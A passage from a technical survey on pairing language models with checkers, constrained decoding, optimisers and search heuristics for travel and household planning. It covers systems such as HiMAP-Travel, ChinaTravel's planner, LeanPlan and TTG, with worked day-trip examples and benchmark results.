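Accurate feedback made a much larger difference. Choi and colleagues also ran ATLAS with live Google searches and, after each plan, told it which constraints the plan had broken. Over three turns of this feedback, the pass rate rose from 26.1% to 83.9%. The feedback was meant to imitate a user asking for changes, but few travellers could spot every violation. The result is therefore better evidence of the value of a reliable checker than of how ATLAS would perform without one.

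### Checking while the plan is being built

*HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) checks each day of a trip before adding it to the plan. If checking waits until the draft is complete, overspending on day 2 may go unnoticed until day 7 has been planned. A coordinator chooses the cities and suggests a budget for each day. Separate planners, all running the same language model, then plan the days in parallel. They don't see one another's reasoning, but they share a small record of the money spent, the restaurants and attractions already used, and the type of transport between cities.

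An ordinary program controls this record through four operations:

- **Check** tests a proposed day without changing the record.
- **Commit** adds the day if it stays within the budget, repeats no restaurant or attraction, and uses a consistent type of transport. Otherwise it returns a specific error, such as "budget exceeded".
- **Checkpoint** saves the current record.
- **Rollback** restores the saved record.

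Only one planner can commit at a time, so two planners cannot both spend the last 200 dollars. If a planner cannot complete its day, the system rolls back and the coordinator changes the trip. In one case, eight people had 6,500 dollars and needed rooms that allowed children under 10. The planner for day 2 could not complete its day in Baltimore, so the coordinator sent the group to Salisbury, Maryland, instead.

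HiMAP-Travel passed 52.65% of TravelPlanner's test requests using Qwen3-8B, after reinforcement learning on the benchmark's 45 training requests. DeepTravel, which plans the days in order, passed 43.98%. This comparison is fair because Bui and colleagues ran DeepTravel themselves with the same model, training method and tools. ATLAS's published result of 35.00% used Gemini 2.5 Pro without such training, so it is weak evidence about which design is better. Hao and colleagues' solver pipeline passed about 90% with GPT-4, far more than any of these three systems.

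Removing the shared record lowered HiMAP-Travel's pass rate on the validation requests from 52.78% to 43.2%. Planning in parallel also saved time. HiMAP-Travel planned a seven-day trip in 72 seconds, compared with 190 for DeepTravel. In slides for the machine-learning conference ICML, Bui and colleagues reported that ATLAS takes about six minutes to produce a three-day plan.

The record covers only three kinds of constraint. It doesn't track minimum stays, so one plan booked a room in Charlotte for a single night although the owner required two. Overspending was the most common problem in a sample of 200 failed plans, at 34%, even though the commit step should prevent it. This is probably because the system always returns a plan, even after three failed rounds. It then returns the attempt with the highest reward, which may be one that the record rejected.

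A planner can also have a high pass rate and still produce poor holidays. The sample instructions tell the planners to choose the cheapest suitable room and to skip meals and attractions on travel days to save money. In one example, a traveller with 1,700 dollars pays for a flight and a room on the first day and has 1,016 dollars left for the other two days. The first day has no meals planned, which TravelPlanner accepts.

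Checking early doesn't prevent bad early choices. In the day trip, committing to the highest-scoring affordable place at each step misses the best plan, even though every choice is valid. Rollback can undo such choices, but Bui and colleagues assume that cancelling a provisional booking is free. That isn't true of non-refundable tickets, so a system should buy nothing until the whole plan has passed its checks.

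### Allowing only possible actions

A stricter method prevents the model from writing an impossible action. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to household tasks in a simulator. A vision-language model, which reads images and text, first explores the rooms and records where the relevant objects are. A language model then writes the plan, using only actions that a PDDL description of the household allows in the current state.

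Before the model chooses each token, the system sets the probability to zero for every token that cannot continue the name of a possible action:

new probability of token *v* ∝ original probability of *v* × *m*(*v*)

Here *m*(*v*) is 1 if *v* can continue a possible action and 0 otherwise. For example, if the fridge is closed, the model can write "open the fridge" but not "take the apple from the fridge". After each complete action, the system updates the state and works out the next set of possible actions.

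Every finished plan can therefore run if the PDDL description is correct and the first stage identified the right objects. It may still miss the goal. Suppose the visitor in the day trip must see the tower. Starting at the museum is allowed because the museum is open and affordable, but it leaves too little money for the tower. A rule that checks only the next step won't block that choice.

Albinhassan and colleagues therefore added a search that tries many continuations and estimates how close each one comes to the goal. They tested the two parts separately with Qwen3.5-27B:

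| Tasks completed | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 61.0% | 15.4% |
| Only possible actions | 98.5% | 32.3% |
| Search | 99.0% | 29.2% |
| Both | 99.0% | 95.5% |

The system needed both parts on ALFWorld, where plans ran to as many as 30 actions, but either part alone was enough on VirtualHome, where successful plans had at most eight. With both parts, a 4-billion-parameter model completed 90.3% of the ALFWorld tasks, while the 27-billion-parameter model completed 26.9% when it chose each action directly from what it saw. Most of the remaining failures came from the first stage, for instance when the model overlooked a fork that blended into a table.

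The method requires control over the model's token probabilities, so it suits open models that developers run themselves. It also needs a complete set of rules for what each action requires and changes. These rules are easier to obtain for a household simulator than for a real travel market.

### Repairing the draft with an optimiser

Google described a third approach in June 2025, for a search feature that suggests day-by-day itineraries. Zhai and Awasthi (2025), in *Optimizing LLM-based trip planning*, explain how it turned a draft into a workable trip:

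1. A Gemini model drafts the trip as a list of activities, each with a suggested duration and a level of importance to the request.
2. The system looks up current opening hours and travel times. It also searches for other relevant activities that could replace any that don't work.
3. For every set of activities small enough to fit in a day, an algorithm finds the best schedule. It scores each set mainly on how closely it matches the draft and whether it is feasible. An impossible day scores zero.
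4. A second algorithm chooses a set for each day, without using any activity twice, to maximise the total score. It starts from the draft and exchanges activities between pairs of days for as long as this raises the total.

The third step is manageable because a day holds few activities. With 12 candidates and at most four per day, there are 793 possible sets. The system schedules them by dynamic programming, which saves the answers to small problems and reuses them in larger ones. A standard version stores the earliest finish time for each set of activities and each last stop. In the day trip, visiting the garden and then the gallery finishes at 14:30 at the earliest. To add the tower at the end, the program uses only that time, and the tower visit then runs from 15:00 to 16:00. For ten activities, there are 3,628,800 orders but only 5,120 entries to store.

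Choosing the sets for all the days together is much harder, because it is a version of set packing, an NP-complete problem, and no known method solves every large case quickly. The exchanges in the fourth step are a form of local search, which stops when no single exchange helps, even if two exchanges together would. Zhai and Awasthi found that local search worked well because the goal is to stay near the draft. In their illustration, the draft schedules a science museum after closing time. The algorithm moves the museum to an earlier slot on day 1, which makes room to move a hike from day 3 to day 2, whose other activities are nearby.

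The optimiser has no direct measure of what the traveller wants. Opening hours don't show whether a museum is "lesser known", for example, but the language model used that preference when it chose the activities. Closeness to the draft therefore serves as a proxy for the traveller's preferences, so nobody has to write them as weights. The weakness is that staying close to the draft also preserves the model's errors in interpreting the request. If the model interpreted "quiet" as "outdoors", the repaired trip will be feasible but full of parks.

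Google gives two examples, one showing what the language model's draft contributes and the other showing what the optimiser contributes. The first request was for a weekend in New York with lesser-known museums and no large crowds. The full system suggested places such as the New York Transit Museum. Without the model's draft, the itinerary also included the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Guggenheim, which are famous and often crowded. The second request was for art museums and panoramic views in San Francisco. The draft included good choices, such as the de Young museum and Coit Tower, but one day required a long trip across the city. The optimiser regrouped the activities so that each day's route made geographic sense.

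Zhai and Awasthi give no overall success rates. Their examples show that the method can work, but not how often the final trip was feasible or how often a repair removed something important.

The day trip shows how such a removal could happen. Suppose the draft is again the museum, the gallery and the tower, and an optimiser has to bring it within 30 euros. It can keep the museum and the gallery, or the gallery and the tower. If it only counts how many places it keeps, the two repairs tie, and it may drop the museum, which the visitor wants most. Importance ratings of 5, 4 and 4 would break the tie in favour of the museum and the gallery. Even then, the optimiser would miss the best plan, which includes the garden, because the garden was not in the draft and so adds nothing to the similarity score.

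### Choosing a method

Sending errors back to the model makes sense when good checkers already exist and a full encoding would take too long to write. It also works with any model, including one available only through a provider. Developers should count the errors after each round and stop once the number no longer falls, because another round with the same prompt is then unlikely to help. On ChinaTravel, the number stopped falling within about five rounds. The system can instead look for new options, as ATLAS does, or ask for a draft that differs from the earlier ones. If the constraints interact as closely as they do in a timetable, it should pass the problem to a solver.

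Checking during generation is better for long plans whose steps share a few countable resources, such as money, vehicles or rooms. The system has to track every resource that an early choice can use up, including less obvious ones such as the number of nights left. It also needs a way to undo steps that are valid in themselves but make the plan impossible to complete. Otherwise, it may reject every later option and never return to the choice that caused the problem.

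Repair works best when the draft is nearly right and much of its value is hard to express formally, as with a holiday or a birthday party. The system should enforce the user's firm requirements as hard constraints and list anything it removed from the draft, with the reason. If it tells a visitor "we dropped the tower to stay within 30 euros", the visitor can offer another 15 euros. Without that note, the visitor may never know that the tower was an option.

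## Using the language model to guide the search

A search program can build the plan step by step and use the language model only to rank the options or supply a formula for scoring them. Because the model never writes the plan itself, the search can abandon a suggestion that doesn't lead to a solution.

### Ordering options and removing them

The language model's advice can change the order in which the search tries its options or remove some of them. If a sound checker has to accept the final plan, neither kind of advice can make the search return an invalid one. Bad ordering slows the search, and removing options can also make it miss a plan that exists.

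Suppose the visitor in the day trip insists on three stops. The only valid plan is then the garden, the gallery and the tower, in that order. A depth-first search adds one place at a time, tests the result and goes back a step when nothing more fits. If the model ranks the garden first, then the gallery, then the tower, the search finds the plan after testing three additions. If the model ranks the museum first, then the tower, the gallery and the garden, the search finds the same plan after testing 26. If the model drops the garden from the list, the search stops after 11 tests and wrongly reports that no plan exists.

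This distinction is less clear under a time limit. With a limit of 15 tests, the museum-first ranking fails too, because the search stops before it reaches the garden. Ordering can also affect the quality of the plan, because a search that stops at its first feasible plan returns whichever one the ranking places earliest.

### How ChinaTravel's planner works

The planner that Shao and colleagues built for ChinaTravel is a depth-first search of this kind. Once it has an encoding of the request, it proceeds as follows:

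1. A fixed rule chooses the type of the next activity. Between 10:30 and 12:30, for example, it chooses lunch if the plan has none yet. After 22:00, if no nearby attraction is open, it sends the traveller back to the hotel.
2. The program looks up candidates of that type in the database.
3. The language model ranks them, given the constraints and the plan so far.
4. The program adds the top candidate and returns to step 1.
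5. When the plan ends with the journey home, the program tests it against the constraints and returns it if it passes.
6. If the plan fails, the program removes the last activity and tries the next candidate. When it runs out of candidates, it goes back another step.

The ranking matters a great deal because the search is limited to five minutes. With reference encodings, the pass rate on the 154 student requests ranged from 19.4% to 45.4% across the five models used for ranking, and DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate.

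The published pseudocode tests the constraints only on finished plans and undoes the latest choice first, which can waste a lot of time. If the first night's hotel is too expensive for the budget, and ten more choices follow with five candidates each, the search could try 9,765,625 ways to finish the trip before changing the hotel. Tracking the money spent, as HiMAP-Travel does, would detect the problem much earlier.

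The planner also simplifies the problem. Every meal and attraction visit lasts 90 minutes, or until closing time if that comes sooner, because Shao and colleagues found durations hard to search over. So the planner never tries a 45-minute lunch, even if that is the only way to catch the last train. The rule in step 1 also selects only one type of activity at a time. If it selects lunch, the search never tries visiting a museum first and having lunch later.

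For these reasons, a failed search does not prove that no plan exists. An earlier search had confirmed that the constraints of each of the benchmark's 300 easy requests could be met, but with reference encodings the planner's best pass rate on them was 74.0%.

### When the full problem is too large

Some problems are so large that a system has to remove options. Shao and colleagues also tested TTG, an integer-programming method in which the number of constraints grows roughly with the cube of the number of places. They cut the places to 22 by having a language model choose the most relevant ones, which risked losing good plans, and divided the day into one-hour slots. A two-day trip still had about 600,000 constraints, too many for the solver to handle reliably. With 15 minutes per request, it found solutions for 23% of two-day trips and 6% of three-day trips.

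One safeguard is to restore options after a failure. *HBTP* (2024) is a planner that builds behaviour trees, structures that control which action a robot takes next. It uses a language model to select the relevant actions and objects. If planning fails or times out, the model receives feedback and expands the selection. Expanding the selection makes success more likely, but it restores completeness only if the selection eventually includes every action the plan might need.

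Removing the wrong part of a task can even produce invalid plans. *Semantic Partial Grounding via LLMs* (2026) uses a language model to delete objects, actions and predicates (the facts PDDL tracks) before the planner starts. If the model deleted the fact that the tower is closed in the morning, the planner could send the visitor there at 10:00. The system checks that the reduced task has a solution, but the paper acknowledges that this solution may be invalid for the original task. A checker must therefore test the plan against the original task.

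Losing some plans is often acceptable. In tests on ten standard domains, *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) found that soundness was important for performance but completeness was not always necessary. For example, a visitor who wants a pleasant day out doesn't need the search to find every good plan.

### Heuristics that the model writes once

A system can have the model write a heuristic as code instead of asking it for advice during the search. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) did this once for each domain in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*. The same researchers later compared frontier models with classical planners.

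One method has a language model write a search heuristic as a Python program. The prompt contains the PDDL domain, the smallest and largest training tasks, example heuristics for two other domains and a list of common mistakes. The method sends this prompt 25 times to get 25 programs, runs each on the training tasks with five minutes per task, and keeps the one that solves the most tasks. The planner then uses that program for every new task in the domain without calling the model again.

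The program that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for Blocksworld computes its estimate by adding 1 for each misplaced block and 2 for each block on top of it. A misplaced block under three others therefore adds 7. The planner uses greedy best-first search, which always continues from the state with the lowest estimate. The estimate can be too high, so the plan may be longer than necessary, but it is always valid because the search uses only legal actions.

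The researchers tested the chosen programs on 720 tasks from eight domains. The test tasks were much larger than the training tasks. In Blocksworld, they had up to 488 blocks, compared with 29 in training. The researchers ran the model-written heuristics in Pyperplan, a slow teaching planner written in Python, and compared them with heuristics in both Pyperplan and Fast Downward, a highly optimised planner written in C++.

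| Heuristic | Planner | Tasks solved, out of 720 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pyperplan | 120 |
| FF, which assumes that actions never undo anything | Pyperplan | 243 |
| FF | Fast Downward | 295 |
| Best of six standard heuristics | Fast Downward | 324 |
| WLF-GPR, learned from training tasks | Fast Downward | 371 |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | Pyperplan | 373 |

The advantage over the standard heuristics came mainly from Spanner and Blocksworld. DeepSeek-R1's heuristics solved 70 Spanner tasks, compared with 30 for each standard heuristic, and 66 Blocksworld tasks, compared with 44 for the best standard heuristic. In Floortile they solved only 4, compared with 14. All the planners in the table used a basic search with at most one heuristic. Competition planners combine several heuristics and other techniques, so this test doesn't show that the new heuristics would beat them.

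A heuristic can also rule out states, because the search treats any state with an infinite estimate as a dead end and may discard it. The prompt includes an instruction to keep the estimate finite for every solvable state, but testing on training tasks cannot guarantee this. DeepSeek-R1's Spanner heuristic avoids the problem by adding a large number to the estimate when there are too few spanners, so the search postpones those states instead of discarding them.

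In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) produced heuristics that work in any domain. Three language models rewrote the heuristics' C++ code over 320 rounds, at an average cost of $16 to $33 per run. On eight domains that the models had not trained on, the best heuristic solved more tasks than the strongest standard one. More accurate heuristics usually take longer to compute, so the method kept fast candidates as well as accurate ones as starting points for later rounds.

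### Heuristics with a proof

A* search ranks each state by the cost of reaching it plus a heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost. It is certain to find a lowest-cost plan if the heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates. Testing can't establish admissibility for every possible task, so in *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write a proof of it along with each heuristic. The proof checker Lean then verified each proof.

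In Miconic, where a lift carries passengers between floors, the heuristic is:

*h* = 2 × (passengers waiting) + (passengers riding) + (other floors the lift must visit)

A waiting passenger needs two actions, boarding and leaving, while a riding passenger only needs to leave. Suppose the lift is on floor 1, one passenger wants to go from floor 3 to floor 5, and another wants to go from 5 to 3. The estimate is 2 × 2 + 0 + 2 = 6, but the shortest plan has seven actions because the lift must visit one of those floors twice.

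The proof shows that *h* is zero at every goal and that no action lowers it by more than the action's cost:

*h*(*s*) ≤ *c*(*a*) + *h*(*s′*)

Here action *a* costs *c*(*a*) and leads from state *s* to state *s′*. Adding up these inequalities along any plan shows that *h* can't exceed the plan's total cost. The proof covers tasks of any size that satisfy its assumptions, which LeanPlan checks before each search. One check exposed an error in a competition task, which marked a tile as clear although a robot was standing on it.

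LeanPlan solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner. On 270 tasks from three new domains, LeanPlan solved 67 and Scorpion solved 51. LeanPlan made no model calls while planning. However, its guarantee does not cover impossible tasks. LeanPlan represents infinity as a very large number, so when it discards a state, the proof shows only that no plan from that state costs less than that number.

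### Learning from the checker which steps are promising

A model can also score partial plans during the search, but its scores may be reliable only on familiar problems. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. *Breaking the Self-Evaluation Barrier* (Shao, You and colleagues, 2025) tested Tree of Thoughts, a method in which the model scores its own partial solutions. GPT-4o solved 81% of problems when the target was 24 but only 47% when it was 28. The researchers suggest this is because the internet contains many examples with 24.

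Their alternative, Reinforced Neuro-Symbolic Planning (RNSP), learns the scores from a checker. The model proposes next steps, the checker removes illegal ones, and the search keeps a fixed number of the most promising states. When a path ends, the checker scores it on each goal *p* and passes the result back to every earlier state *s* on the path:

*v*(*s*, *p*) = the larger of its old value and the new result

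score(*s*) = the smallest *v*(*s*, *p*) over all goals

The smallest value counts because a plan that fails one requirement isn't acceptable, however well it does on the others.

With DeepSeek-V3, RNSP raised success on arithmetic problems from 86% to 93% for a target of 24 and from 36% to 56% for a target of 28. When the task was to choose ten coloured blocks with the highest total value, it raised the share of optimal answers from 8% to 72%. The gain on TravelPlanner was smaller, from 11.1% to 15.6%. But with GPT-4o, Tree of Thoughts did better than RNSP on all three arithmetic targets. For a target of 30, it scored 67% and RNSP scored 56%.

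The scoring formula can rate a state too highly because different plans may satisfy different goals. Suppose the day-trip visitor has to see the tower and spend at most 30 euros. After the museum, one path adds the gallery and stays within the budget, while another adds the tower and exceeds it. The museum then gets the full score for both goals, although no plan that starts there can meet both. Because RNSP keeps only a limited number of states, this mistake can cause it to discard the state that leads to a valid plan.

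### Helping a classical planner that gets stuck

A system can also consult the language model only when the planner can't solve a problem alone. In *Inspire or Predict?*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2025) split each task into ordered subgoals and give them to the planner Fast Downward one at a time. If the planner runs out of time on a subgoal, DeepSeek-R1 either picks one of the currently possible actions or describes an intermediate state for the planner to reach first. The planner then tries the subgoal again.

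A good intermediate state can make the search far easier. If each step has ten possible actions, one search of 12 steps covers 10^12 sequences, while two searches of six steps each cover only two million in total.

| Method | Problems solved, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| Fast Downward | 63 |
| Subgoals, no language model | 112 |
| Subgoals, model picks an action | 111 |
| Subgoals, model describes a state | 125 |

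Most of the improvement came from splitting the task, which didn't require a language model. Fast Downward on its own was also solving a harder problem, because it had to find an optimal plan for the whole task, while the other methods could join plans for separate parts. The three-minute limit excluded time spent waiting for the language model.

The system solved 37 Blocksworld problems when the model picked actions, compared with 40 when it used subgoals alone. The system doesn't undo an action the model has chosen, so each choice rules out every plan that would continue with a different action. In a domain with limited fuel, one wasted journey could make the goal unreachable.

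### Revising and specialising the search program

A language model can also write the whole search program and improve it over several rounds, but a revision that fixes one failure often causes another. *Harnessing LLMs with Direction-Scope Control for Combinatorial Solver Refinement* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this "feasibility oscillation". In one run, a program that had solved all five example problems solved none after a large revision.

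The DiSH system controls what the model changes and how much. It groups similar failures and shows the model a representative case from each group it selects, instead of pages of repeated errors. It also limits the size of the revision according to how many examples already work. The model may replace the whole algorithm when few examples work, but once all of them do, it may change only numerical settings, and only for a clear benefit.

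Limiting the size of revisions raised the survival rate, a measure of how well working programs stay working, from 40.0% to 92.3%. Selecting the feedback alone raised it to only 46.6%. A high survival rate is partly automatic when revisions are small, since a program that barely changes is unlikely to break. But with both controls, the combined score for quality and success on unseen problems also rose, from 67.4% to between 78.2% and 80.3%.

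A program that works well on one kind of problem may do badly on another. *Rethinking LLM-Driven Heuristic Design* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents DASH, which keeps a library of programs for different groups of problems. For a new problem, DASH measures features such as size and clustering and selects a program that did well on similar problems. This reduced the language-model cost of adapting to new kinds of problem by about 90%.

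For round trips with 500 stops, DASH took 3.7 seconds and found routes 0.97% longer than the reference routes. The hand-written method it started from took about 10 seconds and found routes 6.4% longer than the reference. Concorde, a specialised solver for this problem, found the reference routes in 7.3 seconds. With 100 stops, Concorde was faster and more accurate than DASH. A team should therefore look for an established solver before using a language model to design one.

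### What the advice costs

The cost depends mainly on how often the system calls the model. Suppose each request requires a search through 10,000 states, and a call to rank options costs 1 cent and takes one second. For the cost per domain, the table uses Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp's estimate of 77 cents for 25 heuristics from DeepSeek-R1.

| When the system calls the model | Cost of 1,000 requests | Waiting time per request |
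|---|---|---|
| At every state | $100,000 | 2.8 hours |
| Once per request | $10 | 1 second |
| 25 times per domain | $0.77 | None |

At these prices, writing a heuristic becomes cheaper than calling the model once per request after 77 requests. The table leaves out the computing time for testing the 25 programs and the work of preparing training tasks. DeepSeek-R1 also took five to seven hours to write the heuristics for each domain.

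The cost per request varies widely with the model. For each request, ChinaTravel's planner used about 467,000 input tokens and cost 31 cents with GPT-4o but 0.3 cents with DeepSeek-V3.

A heuristic for a whole domain can estimate how many journeys remain, but it doesn't account for an individual visitor's tastes, such as a dislike of crowds. A travel planner could therefore use a reusable heuristic for routes and timing, and call the language model once per request to rank places by the visitor's tastes. If the search keeps low-ranked places at the end of the list, it can still use one when nothing else fits.

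## Getting the best plan within a time limit

A good ranking or heuristic speeds up a search, but a large problem can still take longer than the user can wait. A traveller may give a website a few seconds, and a factory needs its schedule before the morning shift starts. When time runs out, the system has to return something, and the user needs to know how good it is.

### Bounds and the optimality gap

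To measure its progress, an anytime search tracks the objective value of the best feasible plan so far and a bound, which is a value that no feasible plan can beat. When the solver is maximising, the best plan's value rises and the bound falls. The plan is optimal when the two are equal.

A solver usually gets its bound from a relaxation, an easier version of the problem with some constraints loosened or removed. Every feasible plan for the real problem is also allowed in the relaxation, so the relaxation's best score can't be lower than the real problem's. Integer-programming solvers typically relax a problem by letting yes-or-no variables take fractional values. In the day-trip example, the visitor could then see half the museum, paying half the price and earning half the points.

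The optimality gap compares the two numbers:

gap = (bound − best found) / best found

A search on the day trip could go like this:

| Step | Best found | Bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the garden and the gallery | 6 | 15 | 150% |
| Find the museum and the gallery | 9 | 15 | 67% |
| Apply the budget to the bound | 9 | 11 | 22% |
| Find the garden, the gallery and the tower | 10 | 11 | 10% |
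| Rule out the museum, the garden and the gallery | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The first bound is the sum of all four scores. The budget lowers it to 11, because even with fractional visits, 30 euros buys at most the museum, the garden and the gallery. As shown earlier, that combination takes too long. Ruling it out lowers the bound to 10, because no other affordable combination scores more.

Bounds also shorten the search. Once the search has found a plan that scores 10, it can compute an upper bound on the score of any day without the gallery. The relaxation allows the garden, the museum and four fifths of the tower, for 10.2 points. Real scores are whole numbers, so no day without the gallery can beat 10, and the solver can discard 16 of the 65 orderings without checking them.

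If the search stopped after the fourth step, it would return the best plan with a gap of 10%. The gap is the most the user could lose by stopping there, but the actual loss here is zero. On large problems, solvers often find a very good plan early and spend most of their time improving the bound.

The percentage also depends on how the objective is written. If the solver minimises penalties instead of maximising scores, the plan in the fourth step has a penalty of 5 and the bound is 4. The usual formula for minimising, (best found − bound) / best found, gives a gap of 20% for the same plan and bound. Telling the user the difference itself is clearer, such as "at most one point better" or "at most 40 euros cheaper".

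### First feasible, best found and best possible

A search can return the first feasible plan it reaches, the best one it finds before the deadline, or one it has proved to be the best possible. Users can't tell which they have received by looking at the plan. ChinaTravel's planner, a depth-first search guided by a language model, returns its first feasible plan even if most of its five minutes remain. A preference can therefore affect the result only by changing the order in which the search tries options.

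Shao and colleagues tested how much a preference gains from that ordering, and how much more it gains from further search. They took 50 easy requests that the planner had already solved with DeepSeek and reference encodings. From these they made six sets, each adding one preference that was common in user surveys:

- visit as many attractions a day as possible
- spend as little time as possible travelling between places
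- spend as little time as possible travelling to restaurants
- spend as large a share of the money as possible on food
- pay as little as possible for hotels
- stay as close as possible to a named place

The planner ran under three conditions. In the first, it received the original request with no preference. In the second, the request included the preference in words, such as "visit more attractions", so the language model could consider it when ranking places. In the third, the planner also received the preference as a formula, kept searching until the five minutes were up, and returned the feasible plan with the best value on that formula.

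Stating the preference in words improved the results for five of the six preferences but worsened travel time to restaurants. Shao and colleagues suggest that the model misread a complicated preference. Another possible cause is their restaurant prompt, which lists only the name, cuisine, price and recommended dishes, while the prompt for ranking attractions includes an instruction to consider location. The restaurant prompt also covers all the days together, so the model may not know where the traveller will be at lunchtime.

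Searching for the full five minutes improved the plans more than the wording did. The plans found may still not be the best possible, and because the planner computes no bound, nobody can tell how much better a plan could be. The search undoes its latest choices first, so it may never reconsider an early choice like the hotel. If the user wants a cheap hotel, the model's ranking still matters because it determines which hotel the search tries first.

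The 50 requests also favoured this method because the planner had already solved them in time. On a harder request, finding even one feasible plan could take the full five minutes.

Shao and colleagues then combined the preferences into all 15 possible pairs and compared the first two conditions, without the longer search. They ranked the two results for each preference, so an average rank of 1.5 means a tie and a lower number is better. Stating the preferences in words gave an average of 1.43, compared with 1.56 for leaving them out. It came out ahead on ten pairs, behind on four and level on one. (Two of the ten pairs have identical ranks to two decimal places in every column, although their underlying values differ, so one row is probably a copying error.)

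| Pair of preferences | First value, without → with words | Second value, without → with words |
|---|---|---|
| More attractions a day, cheaper hotels | 0.79 → 0.97 | 1,221 → 441 |
| More attractions a day, less travel time | 0.79 → 0.83 | 28.0 → 29.7 |
| Less travel time, cheaper hotels | 30.3 → 44.8 | 1,440 → 585 |
| Larger food share, cheaper hotels | 0.18 → 0.26 | 1,229 → 531 |

The model was good at finding cheap hotels, which it can do from a price list, but bad at accounting for the travel time they added. In the third pair, hotel spending fell by 59% but travel time rose by 48%. Travel time depends on the whole route, which a ranking of individual places doesn't include.

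The two preferences in the last pair overlap, so the apparent success on both may not reflect two separate improvements. Shao and colleagues describe the first as dining quality, but their formula measures food spending as a share of the total. Suppose a trip costs 1,000 yuan, including 200 for food. If the planner cuts 400 yuan from the hotel bill, the food share rises from 20% to 33%, even though the meals are the same.

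### What to return at the deadline

The ranking also affects how often the planner finishes in time. When Shao and colleagues replaced the model's ranking with a random one, the pass rate with reference encodings fell from 74.0% to 30.3% on the easy requests, and from 45.4% to 38.3% on the student requests. The time limit probably explains most of that loss, because a poor ranking mainly slows the search.

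If ChinaTravel's planner has no fully valid plan after five minutes, it considers the plans it has tried that obey the benchmark's travel rules and returns the one that meets the most of the user's own constraints. Shao and colleagues give two accounts of what happens if no plan obeys the travel rules. In one, the planner returns the unfinished plan, and in the other, it returns an empty one. The empty plan is safer, because a traveller could follow an unfinished plan for two days before discovering that it has no train home.

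Counting constraints is simple, but it treats them all as equally important. A plan with a hotel pool but no wheelchair access would tie with one that has wheelchair access but no pool. The count also depends on how the request is translated into constraints. "A twin room near the lake" could become one constraint or two, and splitting it gives the hotel more weight in the comparison. A system that uses this rule should at least ask the user which requirements matter most, and it must label the result as a plan that violates some requirements.

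The right message depends on what the search has when it stops:

| At the deadline | What the user can conclude |
|---|---|
| A feasible plan whose value equals the bound | No plan is better |
| A feasible plan and a higher bound | A better plan may exist, and the gap limits how much better |
| A feasible plan and no bound | The plan is acceptable, but it could be far from the best |
| No plan, search unfinished | A plan may or may not exist |
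| No plan, complete search finished | No plan exists |

These conclusions hold only for the problem as encoded. A program that reports "no plan exists" after every timeout will sometimes do so for trips that are possible.

A system can avoid the outcome in the fourth row by finding a feasible plan before looking for a good one. The simple method from the day trip, which keeps choosing the highest-scoring affordable place, finds the museum and the gallery almost immediately. A language model's draft can also serve as this first plan if it passes the checker. Many solvers accept such a plan as a starting point, and the search can then discard any branch whose bound is 9 or less.

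The time limit should also cover everything the user waits for. ChinaTravel's five-minute limit excludes the language model's response time, so a real traveller would wait longer.

### When the encoding is too large

Some encodings make a problem too hard for a solver regardless of the deadline. TTG, an integer-programming method, solved few of ChinaTravel's longer trips, although it had looked well suited to live use. *To the Globe (TTG)* (Ju, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the original system, in which a language model trained for the task translates a request into symbolic form for the solver. The whole system replies in about five seconds. The translation matched the original request exactly about 91% of the time, and the cost of the itineraries was within about 2% of the optimum for what the user had actually asked for.

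Shao and colleagues adapted TTG's encoding to two benchmarks. On TravelPlanner, it passed 91.7% of validation requests, and the solver averaged just over a second. On ChinaTravel, the adapted encoding passed two of the 154 student requests (1.29%).

TravelPlanner mainly asks for flights, hotels and a few places in each city. ChinaTravel needs a timetable for each day, and TTG's encoding has a yes-or-no variable for every combination of a starting place, a destination, a kind of transport and a time slot. With 22 places, three kinds of transport and 24 one-hour slots, that makes:

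22 × 22 × 3 × 24 = 34,848 variables a day

This accounts for nearly all of the roughly 36,000 variables a day that Shao and colleagues report. The number of constraints grows even faster, roughly as *N*³ × *T* for *N* places and *T* slots. With the same values of *N* and *T*, that gives about 256,000 constraints, most of the reported 320,000 a day. Half-hour slots would double this estimate, and twice as many places would multiply it by eight.

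Those 22 places were two hotels, ten attractions, five restaurants and five stations, while ChinaTravel's database averages about 1,200 attractions, restaurants and hotels per city. Shao and colleagues estimate that the full database would produce more than 10 billion constraints. Even the reduced version is large for the field. Only ten of the 1,065 integer programs in MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection for testing solvers, have more than 320,000 constraints.

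This is why the solver, SCIP, solved so few of the two- and three-day trips in 15 minutes. On the easy requests overall, it returned solutions for 18%, and only 8% passed every test. Shao and colleagues attribute the drop from 18% to 8% to the solver's shortcuts. But an exact solver shouldn't return a plan that violates the constraints it was given, so part of the problem may be that the encoding doesn't match the benchmark's rules.

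One-hour slots can also rule out the best plan. In the day trip, each half-hour journey would count as a full hour, so seeing the garden, the gallery and the tower would take seven hours instead of six. The best remaining plan is to see the museum and the gallery, with a score of 9. The solver would report a gap of zero, because 9 is optimal for an encoding in which every journey takes an hour.

The earlier integer program for the day trip uses start times instead of time slots. It needs only 14 variables: four for the places, four for the start times and one for the order of each of the six pairs. A program in TTG's style, with one kind of transport and half-hour slots, needs 4 × 4 × 12 = 192 variables.

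### A search built for one kind of problem

If the requests are all of one kind, a developer can write a search that exploits their structure. Yuan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *LLMAP*, did this for errands. Their 1,000 test requests describe a trip from an airport to a university, with stops at up to five kinds of place, such as a bank, a pharmacy and a supermarket. A language model reads the request and extracts the kinds of place, any deadline, any required order, and how much the user cares about quality compared with distance. The search then works as follows:

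1. It lists every order in which the user could visit the requested kinds of place, and discards those that break a required order.
2. For each remaining order, it finds the best route through one place of each kind with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths.
3. It discards the route if it misses the deadline or reaches a place that is closed.
4. If any routes remain, it returns the best. Otherwise it leaves out one kind of place and tries again.

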